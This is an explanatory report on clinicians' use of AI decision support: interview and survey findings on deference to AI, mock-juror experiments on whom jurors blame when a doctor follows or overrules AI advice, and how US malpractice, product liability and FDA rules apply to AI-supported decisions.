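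Interviewees disagreed about how an AI should present its answers. Some always wanted more context, while others preferred one definite recommendation, and no answer when the AI was too uncertain. Interviewees suggested treating the AI's output like a report from an outside specialist who knows the subject but has seen only part of the patient's record. This comparison is useful because doctors are used to overruling such a report when they know something the specialist did not.

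*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on the Shared CAIRE project, which combined interviews with simulated care. In the simulations, 21 NHS clinicians each held three mock consultations with actors. Diabetes doctors had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin, and obstetric doctors whether to advise a caesarean. The AI was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had written in advance. In each specialty, its recommendation followed clinical guidance in one scenario, contradicted it in another and oversimplified an ambiguous case in the third.

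The researchers compared an ordinary consultation with five ways of adding AI. In some, the AI recommended a treatment, with or without supporting information. In another, it only gave relevant facts, such as the risk of the womb tearing during labour. In two, the AI talked to the patient before the doctor did.

Clinicians generally preferred the facts without a recommendation. They said that figures saved them from searching through guidelines and were easy to show to a patient, while a recommendation made a complicated choice look black and white. Recommendations also left out things they considered important, such as a woman's traumatic previous birth. However, the format clinicians prefer may not be the one that helps them most. They can't easily check a risk figure either. One obstetric doctor said that the statistics simply looked familiar, and others asked where the numbers came from.

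Many clinicians found it unsettling to disagree with the AI. One obstetric doctor began to wonder whether she was on the wrong track. A diabetes doctor felt guilty that she might not know something she should, but still thought the recommendation was wrong. Lawton and colleagues use the term "algorithmic deference" for when clinicians follow a recommendation they believe is second-best, and are most concerned about those who do so to protect themselves from blame. A clinician who defers in this way knows she is doing it, unlike one with automation bias, so a better explanation or a reminder to stay alert would not stop her.

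The interviews show that clinicians felt this pressure, but the researchers did not count how often the clinicians gave in to it. All of them said the clinician would be liable if the patient came to harm. They may have found disagreement more stressful than usual because the researchers were recording them.

In one design tested in consultations with actors playing patients, the AI and the patient agreed on a treatment before the clinician became involved, and she could simply approve it. Every clinician who had this option chose to see the patient instead. In 41 of 53 consultations, the actor reported that the clinician had not mentioned using AI, although a few of the 53 appear to have involved no AI. Most of the actors did not mind.

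The project also asked a panel of patients what would happen if a doctor and an AI disagreed. Panel members said they would not know which to believe and might lose confidence in both. They expected people to blame the clinician whether or not she followed the AI. A doctor who expects this too has a reason to keep a disagreement with the AI to herself, or to avoid one. But patients may react differently to a real disagreement, when their own doctor explains why the software is wrong in their case.

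### How many clinicians use AI decision support

The largest recent survey covers 1,692 US physicians, who answered between 15 January and 2 February 2026. In the full results, published in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of those who answered the question said they used AI for at least one purpose. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives the share who use AI in their practices as more than four in five. That figure, 81%, includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

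Most of this use is not for diagnosis:

| What physicians use AI for | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
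| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Billing and visit notes are mainly clerical, and a research summary may not concern a particular patient. Draft replies and care plans are harder to classify because they can contain medical advice that the doctor has to check. Only about one in six physicians reported using AI to help with diagnosis, which is the focus of most of the experiments on over-reliance.

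That figure probably misses some decision support. The survey listed predictions of health risks as a separate use, and a doctor who receives a sepsis alert from the hospital's record system may not think of it as AI. But doctors interested in AI may have been more willing to complete the voluntary survey. The American Medical Association cautions that it did not check the answers against what hospitals had installed, and that part of the growth may reflect doctors getting better at recognising AI.

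AI use may be lower in Britain than in the US. Lawton and colleagues cite a 2024 Alan Turing Institute survey of UK doctors in which, according to its title, one in four were using AI. In the same year, 48% of the US physicians reported at least one use. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough. In the British survey, just 30% of the clinicians clearly understood who was responsible if an AI system led to a wrong decision. The Shared CAIRE clinicians were all certain that they would be responsible, perhaps because they had just made the decision themselves.

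In the American survey, 88% of physicians worried about AI causing a loss of skill, counting those who were only "mildly concerned". More were somewhat or very concerned about today's students and trainees (70%) and their colleagues (about 40%) than about themselves (28%). Among those with less than ten years in practice, 35% were concerned about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years.

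Trainees may well be at greater risk, since they could fail to acquire a skill that older doctors already have. But experience does not guarantee protection, since the Polish colonoscopists whose detection rate fell after AI was introduced were all highly experienced.

### What clinicians know about the tools' limits

Of the American physicians, 27% had received no training in AI from any source. Among those who had received some, 11% described it as "a lot", which is about 8% of all who answered. 92% wanted more. But a course in AI may not cover the product a doctor uses, so a doctor could score well on a test about language models without knowing how often her hospital's software misses a bleed.

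None of these studies tested whether clinicians knew their own tools' error rates, so it remains unknown how many could rely on them safely. The indirect evidence is not encouraging. Health Education England's interviewees thought that most healthcare workers did not know enough to ask meaningful questions about a model. In the sepsis study, clinicians rarely adjusted their trust in the tool to the kind of patient they were treating, although someone who knew where it was weak would have done so.

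Clinicians can also misread the confidence figures that some tools display. Health Education England gives the example of an AI that reports 80% certainty but is right only 70% of the time. This kind of fault is common in neural networks, and a doctor cannot detect it from the screen.

Clinicians say they want such evidence. In the American survey, 88% considered it important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and effectiveness and keep monitoring it. Several of the intensive care clinicians said they would read about a tool's testing before deciding whether to use it. That is a sensible way to choose a tool, but a published trial can't show how it performs on their own hospital's patients.

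Least is known about doctors' use of general chatbots without their hospital's approval. The American Medical Association found that 77% of physicians use AI at least once a week in their private lives, so most have a chatbot or similar tool available. It also found that 71% had privacy concerns about tools that their institution does not provide, compared with 42% for tools that it does. But the published results do not show how many physicians enter patients' details into an outside chatbot, or how many of the 39% who use AI to summarise research do so with a product that their hospital has checked. Doctors may be reluctant to admit to either in a survey. Hospitals can't find out from their own records, because these do not include the questions that doctors type into their private phones or the answers that they act on.

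## Experiments on whom jurors and doctors blame

Clinicians and patients in the Shared CAIRE project both expected the clinician to take the blame. Researchers test such expectations by describing an invented lawsuit to members of the public and asking them to judge the doctor.

Researchers study blame with invented cases partly because real lawsuits offer little evidence. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that most malpractice claims end in a private settlement and the rest can take years. Courts have also set few precedents on AI so far. With an invented case, researchers can change one detail, such as whether the doctor agreed with the AI, and keep everything else the same. The results matter even for claims that never reach a jury, because lawyers settle partly based on what they think a jury would decide.

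### Accepting or rejecting a chemotherapy dose

Some legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed an AI's unusual advice would be taking a legal risk, since malpractice law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults.

Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved system called Oncology-AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. This 2 × 2 design gave four versions of the story, and the treatment harmed the patient in all of them. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made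 the same decision, and a higher rating meant a lower risk of liability.

The researchers set out four models of how people might judge the doctor:

| Model | What counts in the doctor's favour | Predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Follow AI | Accepting the AI's advice | High for accepting either dose, low for rejecting either |
| Follow standard care | Giving the standard dose | High for accepting standard advice and for rejecting nonstandard advice |
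| Follow both | Each of these separately | Highest for accepting standard advice, lowest for rejecting it, the other two in between |
| Discretionary | Neither | About the same in all four versions |

The mean rating was 5.77 for accepting standard advice, 5.09 for accepting nonstandard advice, 4.55 for rejecting nonstandard advice and 3.87 for rejecting standard advice. The "follow both" model predicts this order. On average, accepting the advice raised the rating by about 1.2 points and giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.7. The "follow AI" model accounts for only the first effect, and the "follow standard care" model for only the second.

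Tobia and colleagues found a single cluster of ratings in every version, and 77% of participants rated both the AI's advice and standard care at or above the midpoint for importance. This suggests that most participants weighed both. If the averages had instead combined one group judging only by the AI's advice with another judging only by standard care, the ratings would have split into a high and a low cluster when the two conflicted, as when the doctor accepted the nonstandard dose.

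The doctor who accepted the unusual dose therefore fared slightly better than the one who rejected it and gave the standard dose, contrary to the scholars' warning. Both fared worse than a doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose.

The researchers excluded 693 people who failed comprehension checks and 11 others, leaving 1,356 for analysis. Of these, 761 had read about a doctor who accepted the advice and 595 about one who rejected it, so the checks may have removed more people from some versions than from others. The results held when the researchers included everyone.

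### German physicians as court experts

In a US malpractice trial, a lay jury usually weighs testimony from experts hired by each side. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert instead, and that expert's opinion often decides whether the care was acceptable. A German doctor's legal risk therefore depends largely on what other doctors consider reasonable.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the chemotherapy experiment with US adults and extended it to German adults and to physicians at four German university hospitals. Including German adults helped separate the effect of nationality from that of medical training. The US and German adults imagined that they were jurors, and the physicians imagined that they were medical experts. The researchers told all participants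 that the treatment had caused the harm and that only the doctor's conduct was in question.

| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
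| Average gain from accepting the advice | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average gain from giving the standard dose | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Participants analysed | 1,356 | 1,202 | 1,358 | 248 |

(The paper prints the physicians' mean for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

US adults' ratings were in the same order as in 2020, but the differences were much smaller. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. People may have become more tolerant of doctors who overrule an AI, though the two studies also recruited participants in different ways and worded the question slightly differently. The paper appeared in September 2026, but its data were collected two to three years earlier, before much of the growth in AI use that American physicians have since reported.

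Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that "follow both" best describes all three groups, but the evidence for this is weak among the physicians. A doctor can give the standard dose either by accepting standard advice or by rejecting nonstandard advice, so a preference for standard care appears statistically as an interaction between the type of advice and whether the doctor accepts it. That interaction was clear in both lay groups but not among the physicians (P = 0.23), who rated accepting the advice significantly higher than rejecting it. The physicians' ratings fit "follow AI" at least as well as "follow both", although 248 people are too few to rule out a modest preference for standard care.

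The paper also reports that, in all three groups, judgements of doctors who accepted nonstandard advice and doctors who rejected it were statistically equivalent. It counted any difference below half a standard deviation as equivalent, which is about 0.8 points among the US adults. That threshold is larger than the 0.71-point gap for standard advice, which the paper treats as important. Among US adults, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.10 points in favour of rejecting to 0.36 in favour of accepting. Among the physicians, it extended to 0.67 in favour of accepting, so a physician serving as a court's expert could still judge a doctor who accepted nonstandard advice noticeably more favourably.

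On average, physicians rated the doctor 0.67 points higher than US adults did, and German adults rated her 0.19 points lower than US adults did. Since the German public was stricter than the US public, the physicians' leniency probably comes from their profession, not their country. But the physicians were volunteers from teaching hospitals, and few may have had a court expert's experience of finding fault with colleagues.

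### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave 1,334 US adults a description of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed that left a stroke patient with irreversible brain damage or a lung cancer that proved fatal. Participants answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. Answering "no" meant siding with the patient or family who sued.

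The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In two, the AI had also found nothing, and in the other two it had flagged the abnormality. One version of each pair also gave an error rate. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*, report how many participants sided against the radiologist:

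| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also found nothing, and 1% of its negative findings are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

(Xi and Shroff swap the 63.5% and 65.2% in one comparison, but the two are too close for this to matter.) In the fifth version, the AI had flagged the abnormality and participants learned that half of its positive findings were wrong. Xi and Shroff report that this also made them less likely to side against the radiologist, but don't give the percentages.

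When a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged, about 17 more jurors in 100 sided against her than when she missed it without any AI. When the AI had missed it too, at most about six fewer in 100 sided against her than when she had no AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* quotes Bernstein's explanation that people tend to think of AI as magic and feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits the false discovery rate of 50%, because a radiologist has good reason not to accept a flag she can't confirm on the scan if half of the AI's flags are wrong. It fits the false omission rate less well, because jurors who hear that only 1% of negative findings are wrong learn that the AI is nearly always right when it finds nothing. They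 may instead have concluded that this bleed was unusually hard to see, or that a radiologist could reasonably trust her own reading when such an accurate system agreed with it.

Both rates depend on how common the condition is, so a lawyer who cited a maker's overall rate could make a radiologist's decision look better or worse than it was. A hospital that had measured the rates on its own patients could give the jury a fairer picture.

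### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

Bernstein's team next tested whether jurors care how the radiologist came to disagree with the AI. The study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, and its preprint is titled *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The 282 participants read about the same missed bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. After the radiologist reported no bleeding, the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse.

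In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's flag visible. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with the flag. The conclusion and the harm were the same in both versions, but 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient when there was one reading, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) when there were two.

The first figure is close to the 72.9% in the earlier study, which used the same case. The second is slightly below the 56.3% who blamed a radiologist working without AI. Reading first therefore seems to remove most or all of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, although the comparison is between groups from two different experiments.

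Jurors may have valued the independent first opinion or just the second look. The experiment can't distinguish these because no juror read about a radiologist who looked twice with the flag visible both times. The difference matters because a hospital can limit second looks to disagreements, but must hide the AI's output for every scan to get an independent opinion. AJMC (2026), a news site on managed care, notes that it is also unknown whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality too.

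Two readings take longer than one, and Bernstein described this to AJMC as a trade-off between reading time and legal risk. The reading order may also affect accuracy. In the trial that compared reading orders, doctors who saw the AI's answer first made better final decisions, so a department that adopts the order jurors prefer could miss more diagnoses.

### Protection for agreeing or a penalty for disagreeing

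All of these experiments found that people judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting good advice than for following bad advice, at least when the advice matched ordinary practice. Their results differ on whether a doctor is legally better or worse off with AI than without it.

The chemotherapy experiments don't show how blame compares with and without AI, because every doctor in them had one. When Tobia and colleagues write that accepting standard advice reduces liability, they mean compared with rejecting it. Bernstein's first study included a doctor without AI. Compared with that doctor, those who disagreed with the AI were blamed more, but those who agreed with it weren't blamed less. *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (2006), an older experiment with a computer aid, found the reverse. Doctors who followed the aid were blamed less than those who didn't use one, while doctors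 who defied it were blamed about as much as those who didn't use one.

Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006), in *DOES DECISION AID USE INFLUENCE MALPRACTICE VERDICTS?*, sent a DVD of a realistic filmed trial about appendicitis to 1,000 US adults eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers. In some versions, the doctor used a decision aid that adds up the patient's symptoms into a score. The 2006 conference report found that jurors were most likely to rule against a doctor who had ignored a score pointing to appendicitis. In the journal paper, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), use of the aid had no influence on the verdict, but jurors who found the doctor liable wanted more severe punishment if the doctor had defied the aid.

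These differences may come from the tools, since a symptom score that a doctor adds up is not much like an AI that reads scans, or from changing attitudes over two decades. Participants also answered different questions, and a rating of 5 out of 7 for reasonableness doesn't translate into a chance of winning a case. Almost every doctor in the chemotherapy experiments scored above the midpoint of 4, even when she had rejected standard advice, while most of the radiologists lost their cases. People may forgive a questionable choice of treatment more readily than a missed bleed, or more people may agree that a reasonable doctor *could* have acted as this one did than that she met her duty.

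### The incentive to agree, or to order another test

A radiologist who knew these results would see little to gain from overruling an AI's flag. Nobody sues if she is right and the patient is well, but the AI's recorded answer can be used against her if she is wrong. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients then experience anxiety and undergo unnecessary tests.

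The doctor can protect herself without accepting the flag, by ordering another scan or keeping the patient in for observation. Doctors call this defensive medicine when they do it mainly to avoid being sued. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with minor head trauma, the AI wrongly flagged about 90, so a department that followed up every flag would give about 90 people a test they didn't need.

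None of the mock-juror experiments observed doctors practising defensive medicine, and none asked jurors to judge a doctor who had ordered another test. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, accordingly reports defensive medicine as Bernstein's concern rather than as a finding.

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) comes closest to testing how responsibility affects doctors' decisions. Liu and Wu randomly divided 96 Chinese physicians into four equal groups and had them diagnose ten written cases, first alone and then after seeing advice from ChatGPT. One group read that the physician bore full responsibility for the diagnosis, and a second read that the physician and AI developers shared it equally. In a third group, the software reminded physicians of their responsibility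 whenever they and the AI disagreed. The control group received no such instructions.

Final accuracy was 71.7% in the reminder group, 59.6% in the full-responsibility group, 59.2% in the control group and 49.6% in the shared group, though the shared group's lower accuracy could be due to chance. Physicians who bore full responsibility endorsed the AI's reasoning less often, and changed their diagnoses less often, than those in the shared and reminder groups. This is the opposite of what one would expect if fear of blame drove doctors towards the AI.

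This is only weak evidence against the incentive. With 24 physicians in each group, the comparison between full responsibility and the control can't rule out a difference of nine points in either direction. Reading a sentence on a screen also didn't expose the physicians to a lawsuit, and they couldn't order another test. To find out whether hospitals' use of AI leads to defensive medicine, researchers would need to count follow-up scans after AI flags that radiologists considered false, before and after the radiologists learn how jurors treat disagreement with the AI.

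### From a questionnaire to a courtroom

Participants in the recent experiments read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors spend days on a case and then have to persuade one another. A juror who knows that AI can be wrong might convince the others that it isn't always right, or a confident majority might strengthen the belief that it is.

In court, jurors would also hear experts from both sides. The defence's expert could give reasons why a careful radiologist might dismiss the flag, much as the error rates did in Bernstein's study, and the patient's expert could point to the bleed on the screen. The filmed trial of 2008 suggests that such detail matters, because the verdict depended on whether the doctor's decision to operate fitted the patient's symptoms, and using the aid made no difference. Jurors who know little else about a case may give the AI's opinion more weight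 than they would at trial.

Every story also ends in harm to the patient. This is realistic, because patients rarely sue without it, but it makes the doctor's error look more obvious than it was at the time. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* calls this hindsight bias and quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that jurors find it hard to excuse a specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them. A correct AI flag may have the same effect by showing jurors that the bleed was detectable.

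Because the patient is harmed in every scenario, the experiments also can't separate the effect of agreeing with the AI from the effect of the AI being wrong. A doctor who accepted the advice followed a mistaken system, while one who rejected it overruled a system that seems to have been right. Participants may have been punishing the rejection of correct advice. They might blame a doctor much less for rejecting bad advice if the patient was then harmed for another reason, but none of these experiments tested that.

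Tobia and colleagues stress that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how often patients come to harm. Suppose a doctor is confident that the AI is wrong about a certain kind of patient. Out of 100 such patients, following the AI would harm 10 and overruling it would harm 2. If every harmed patient sued, and jurors ruled against her in 50% of cases when she had followed the AI and 73% when she had overruled it, she would lose five cases by following it and one or two by overruling it. The higher chance of losing a case after overruling the AI should change her decision only when she has little reason to prefer her own judgment.

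### Who else jurors might blame

The mock jurors in the chemotherapy and radiology experiments could judge only the doctor, not the hospital for choosing a poor system or the maker for building one. When studies offer a choice, people still tend to put most of the blame on the doctor. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who reported that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, because they believed that the physician controlled how the technology was used. Physicians assign liability to developers and institutions more often than the public does, according to the research summarised in *From Assistance to Autonomy*.

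Some people would blame the software itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 US adults to divide the fault for harm from generative AI among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the AI. The cases were not about clinicians, though one concerned a weight-loss plan. About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

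In 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed it. In a hospital, the user would usually be the clinician and the victim the patient. If jurors in malpractice trials behave the same way, they could assign a doctor or patient blame that they would rather have given to the AI, and the patient could lose compensation as a result. How much either would lose depends on whom the law allows the patient to sue and how it divides the damages.

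## What the law says when an AI-supported decision harms a patient

A patient harmed by an AI-supported decision can sue the clinician, the hospital, the software's maker, or all three. The patient can't sue the AI system itself, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Courts have decided very few such cases, so lawyers work mainly from older rulings about doctors, hospitals and products.

### What the patient has to prove

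Suppose the man who hit his head had a bleed, the radiologist reported none, and he now has permanent brain damage. To win a negligence claim against her, he has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm.

A duty of care is usually easy to establish, because a clinician who reads a patient's scan owes that patient reasonable care. Other people's duties are less clear. A doctor who approves a chatbot's draft for a patient she has never met probably owes the patient a duty too, but the engineer who set the software's threshold may not.

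A breach means the radiologist's work fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same circumstances. Courts usually learn this from expert witnesses. A mistake alone isn't a breach, since careful radiologists also miss bleeds. When AI is involved, the experts must also explain what a careful radiologist would have known about the software and how closely she would have checked it. For a new tool, there may be no common practice to describe. In a policy brief on liability, Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, notes that the patient must show that the decision to follow or depart from the model was unreasonable. A model can work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, so its average accuracy doesn't settle whether the radiologist should have trusted it with this patient.

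To prove causation, the patient has to show that he would probably have avoided the damage with proper care. If a careful reading would have found such a bleed only 40% of the time, he would normally lose in England, even if the radiologist signed the report without opening the scan. Some US states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome, so he might receive something there.

Experiments can help a court judge what careful reading would have achieved. In the Nottingham mammography study, readers without AI found a median of 71% of the cancers that the software had missed. A woman whose radiologist had relied on the same software could cite this result to argue that an independent reading would probably have found her cancer. The radiologist's lawyers would reply that 71% is an average and that her cancer was hard to detect.

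AI also adds possible causes of a patient's injury. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* points out that developers, data providers, hospitals and clinicians may all contribute to one decision. The patient may not be able to tell whether biased training data, a wrong setting or a hurried reading caused the injury.

Harm means an actual injury, so a missed bleed that heals by itself gives the patient no claim for damages. An injury can also be real but impossible to prove in an individual case. For example, some women in the MASAI screening trial may have had surgery for cancers that would never have harmed them, but none of them could prove that her own cancer was harmless.

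### Claims against the hospital and the maker

A hospital is normally vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, meaning that it is responsible for the harm they cause. It can't be vicariously liable for the software, because only a person can commit the underlying wrong. The patient can also claim that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it bought a tool without testing it on its own patients or gave radiologists too little time to check the tool's output. Hospitals that adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before any independent evaluation might have found such a claim hard to defend against. But the evidence is in the hospital's files, and the patient has to know what to ask for.

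The patient can sue the maker for negligence or under product liability law, which may require a maker to pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. The patient must still prove a defect, and a wrong answer is not necessarily one. If the maker accurately stated a sensitivity of 90%, a single miss is consistent with that rate. The patient has a better case if the software did worse than its stated rate on similar people, or if the maker knew of a weakness and didn't disclose it.

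### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

The radiologist could have missed the bleed in two ways. The software may have left the scan unflagged and she followed it, or the software may have flagged the bleed and she overruled it. The questions for a court are different in each case:

| | The AI misses the bleed and she follows it | The AI flags the bleed and she overrules it |
|---|---|---|
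| Breach by the radiologist | Would a careful radiologist have looked further without a flag? | Would a careful radiologist have rejected this flag? |
| Causation | Would her own careful reading have found the bleed? | Would accepting the flag have led to treatment in time? |
| Carelessness by the hospital | Did it test the tool and allow time for review? | Did it tell her how often flags are right, and what to do about disagreements? |
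| Liability of the maker | Was the miss a defect, or within the stated error rate? | Usually none, because the output was right |

If a radiologist follows the software, her best defence is that other careful radiologists would have done the same. The experiments on automation bias partly support this, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. But the patient can answer that the radiologist's job was to read the scan, with or without the software. Relying on a missing flag is even harder to defend if the software's maker told users not to rule out a bleed on that basis, as the maker of Annalise does.

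When the radiologist overrules a correct flag, the patient has less trouble showing that someone could have found the bleed, because the software did. He must still prove that rejecting the flag was unreasonable. In the earlier example of minor head trauma, about half of the flags were false, so careful radiologists would often overrule them and usually be right. Her defense depends on how she made the decision. A note that she had looked at the marked spot again and compared it with an old scan would help her. Mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had first read the scan without the AI.

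A hospital that required its radiologists to use an AI tool, or scheduled ten seconds for them to read each scan, may be more at fault than the radiologist. The patient doesn't have to work out who was most at fault before suing. Lawyers commonly name everyone involved as defendants and let them blame one another.

### United States: few rulings, and mostly against doctors

State law governs malpractice in the United States, and states word the standard of care differently. Most compare the doctor with a competent physician in the same specialty anywhere in the country, while some give more weight to local practice. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), negligence liability currently falls on physicians in general, hospitals may share it, and AI makers' exposure is limited.

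Stanford HAI describes several obstacles for patients who sue the maker. Courts have hesitated to apply product liability to software because it isn't a tangible object. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed. For a learned model, the patient might have to prove that a model trained on different data would have caught this bleed without making worse errors in other patients, which is difficult for someone who can't inspect the model.

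Federal approval of a device can also bar a claim under state law, a rule called pre-emption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court applied the rule to devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that the FDA had cleared only as substantially equivalent to an older one. Most AI devices reach the market by this easier route, so pre-emption probably has a modest effect on AI.

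#### The Alabama heart-screening case

Commentators most often cite the Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 ruling in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a family clinic for a heart check, after his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic offered up to 31 tests under licence from HeartWise. Clinic staff sent the measurements to HeartWise's headquarters, where employees typed them into software that marked each result as normal or abnormal.

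The software marked Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors judged his heart tracing normal and reviewed the report. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner then told Sampson he was healthy. He died less than three weeks later of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The licence did say this, but the court gave several reasons for rejecting the negligence claim against HeartWise:

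- Under the licence, HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. The clinic's doctors had to interpret it.
- The widow accused HeartWise of failures in diagnosis and referral, which were the doctors' tasks. She did not allege that it had entered data wrongly or that its rules for marking results were inaccurate, and she had no evidence of either.
- She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but her complaint had not said so. Her own heart specialist testified that he wasn't criticising HeartWise. In his view, the programme suited people in their fifties, and the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it.
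- Alabama's malpractice statute governs claims about medical care, and both sides agreed that it did not apply to HeartWise.

The ruling therefore doesn't show that a licence protects a developer from every claim. The Alabama Supreme Court accepted that a serious mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it treated correct data entry and accurate rules as HeartWise's responsibility. The widow's claim might have had a better chance if she had had evidence of a software fault.

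The court did not decide who was to blame for Sampson's death either. It revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors because those defendants had never asked the lower court to dismiss them. It also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over its website advertising, because the family had evidence that the advertising helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. A developer can evidently be sued if its marketing promises a thorough assessment but its contract promises only a limited screening tool.

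The case is also limited as a precedent for AI, because the judgment describes software that applied screening rules from a university centre and doesn't mention a learned model. The court therefore didn't have to address the difficulty of finding a fault inside a neural network.

The court assumed the doctors would review and interpret the results. But one of the doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. On that evidence, the clinic had relied on a measurement and a label for the ultrasound, the most important test.

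#### Newer cases

Later cases have not filled the gap. In a case that did not involve AI, the Alabama Supreme Court (2024) let a plaintiff bring product liability claims against a hospital but held those claims to the standard of care in the malpractice statute. A patient who sues an Alabama hospital claiming that its software was defective must therefore still prove substandard care.

ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes *Winters v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit that combines product liability with new California laws on AI in health. A court in San Francisco is handling it together with other suits over ChatGPT. The law firm expects the lawsuit's arguments to create risks for health care providers too. But the claim is against the developer of a chatbot that people consult directly, so even a clear victory would leave open how to divide the blame when a doctor uses AI to help treat a patient.

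Bettelheim quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies algorithms, as saying that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. Courts may be moving that way on AI in general, but in the article's only medical ruling, the Alabama case, the negligence claim against the developer failed.

#### The FDA's test of independent review

The federal 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, on the assumption that clinicians review its recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. Software must meet four conditions to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, it must work with medical information, and it must support or advise a health professional. It must also let the professional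 independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that its maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

Software that analyzes head CTs fails the first condition, so it is a device even if its output comes with a clear explanation. The independent-review condition matters mainly for software that uses records, test results and text.

To meet this condition, a maker has to explain the software's inputs, methods, data sources, testing and limitations in plain language, according to the National Law Review. The FDA also considers how automated the software is and whether the decision is urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved its discussion of urgency from one condition to another without changing its approach, and still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. A maker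 of software for hospital wards may therefore not know whether its product meets the FDA's conditions.

The FDA used to insist that software give a list of options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it will now refrain from regulating software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single answer does not necessarily invite more deference than a list. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far more often when GPT-4 gave them a list of five than when it gave a single answer.

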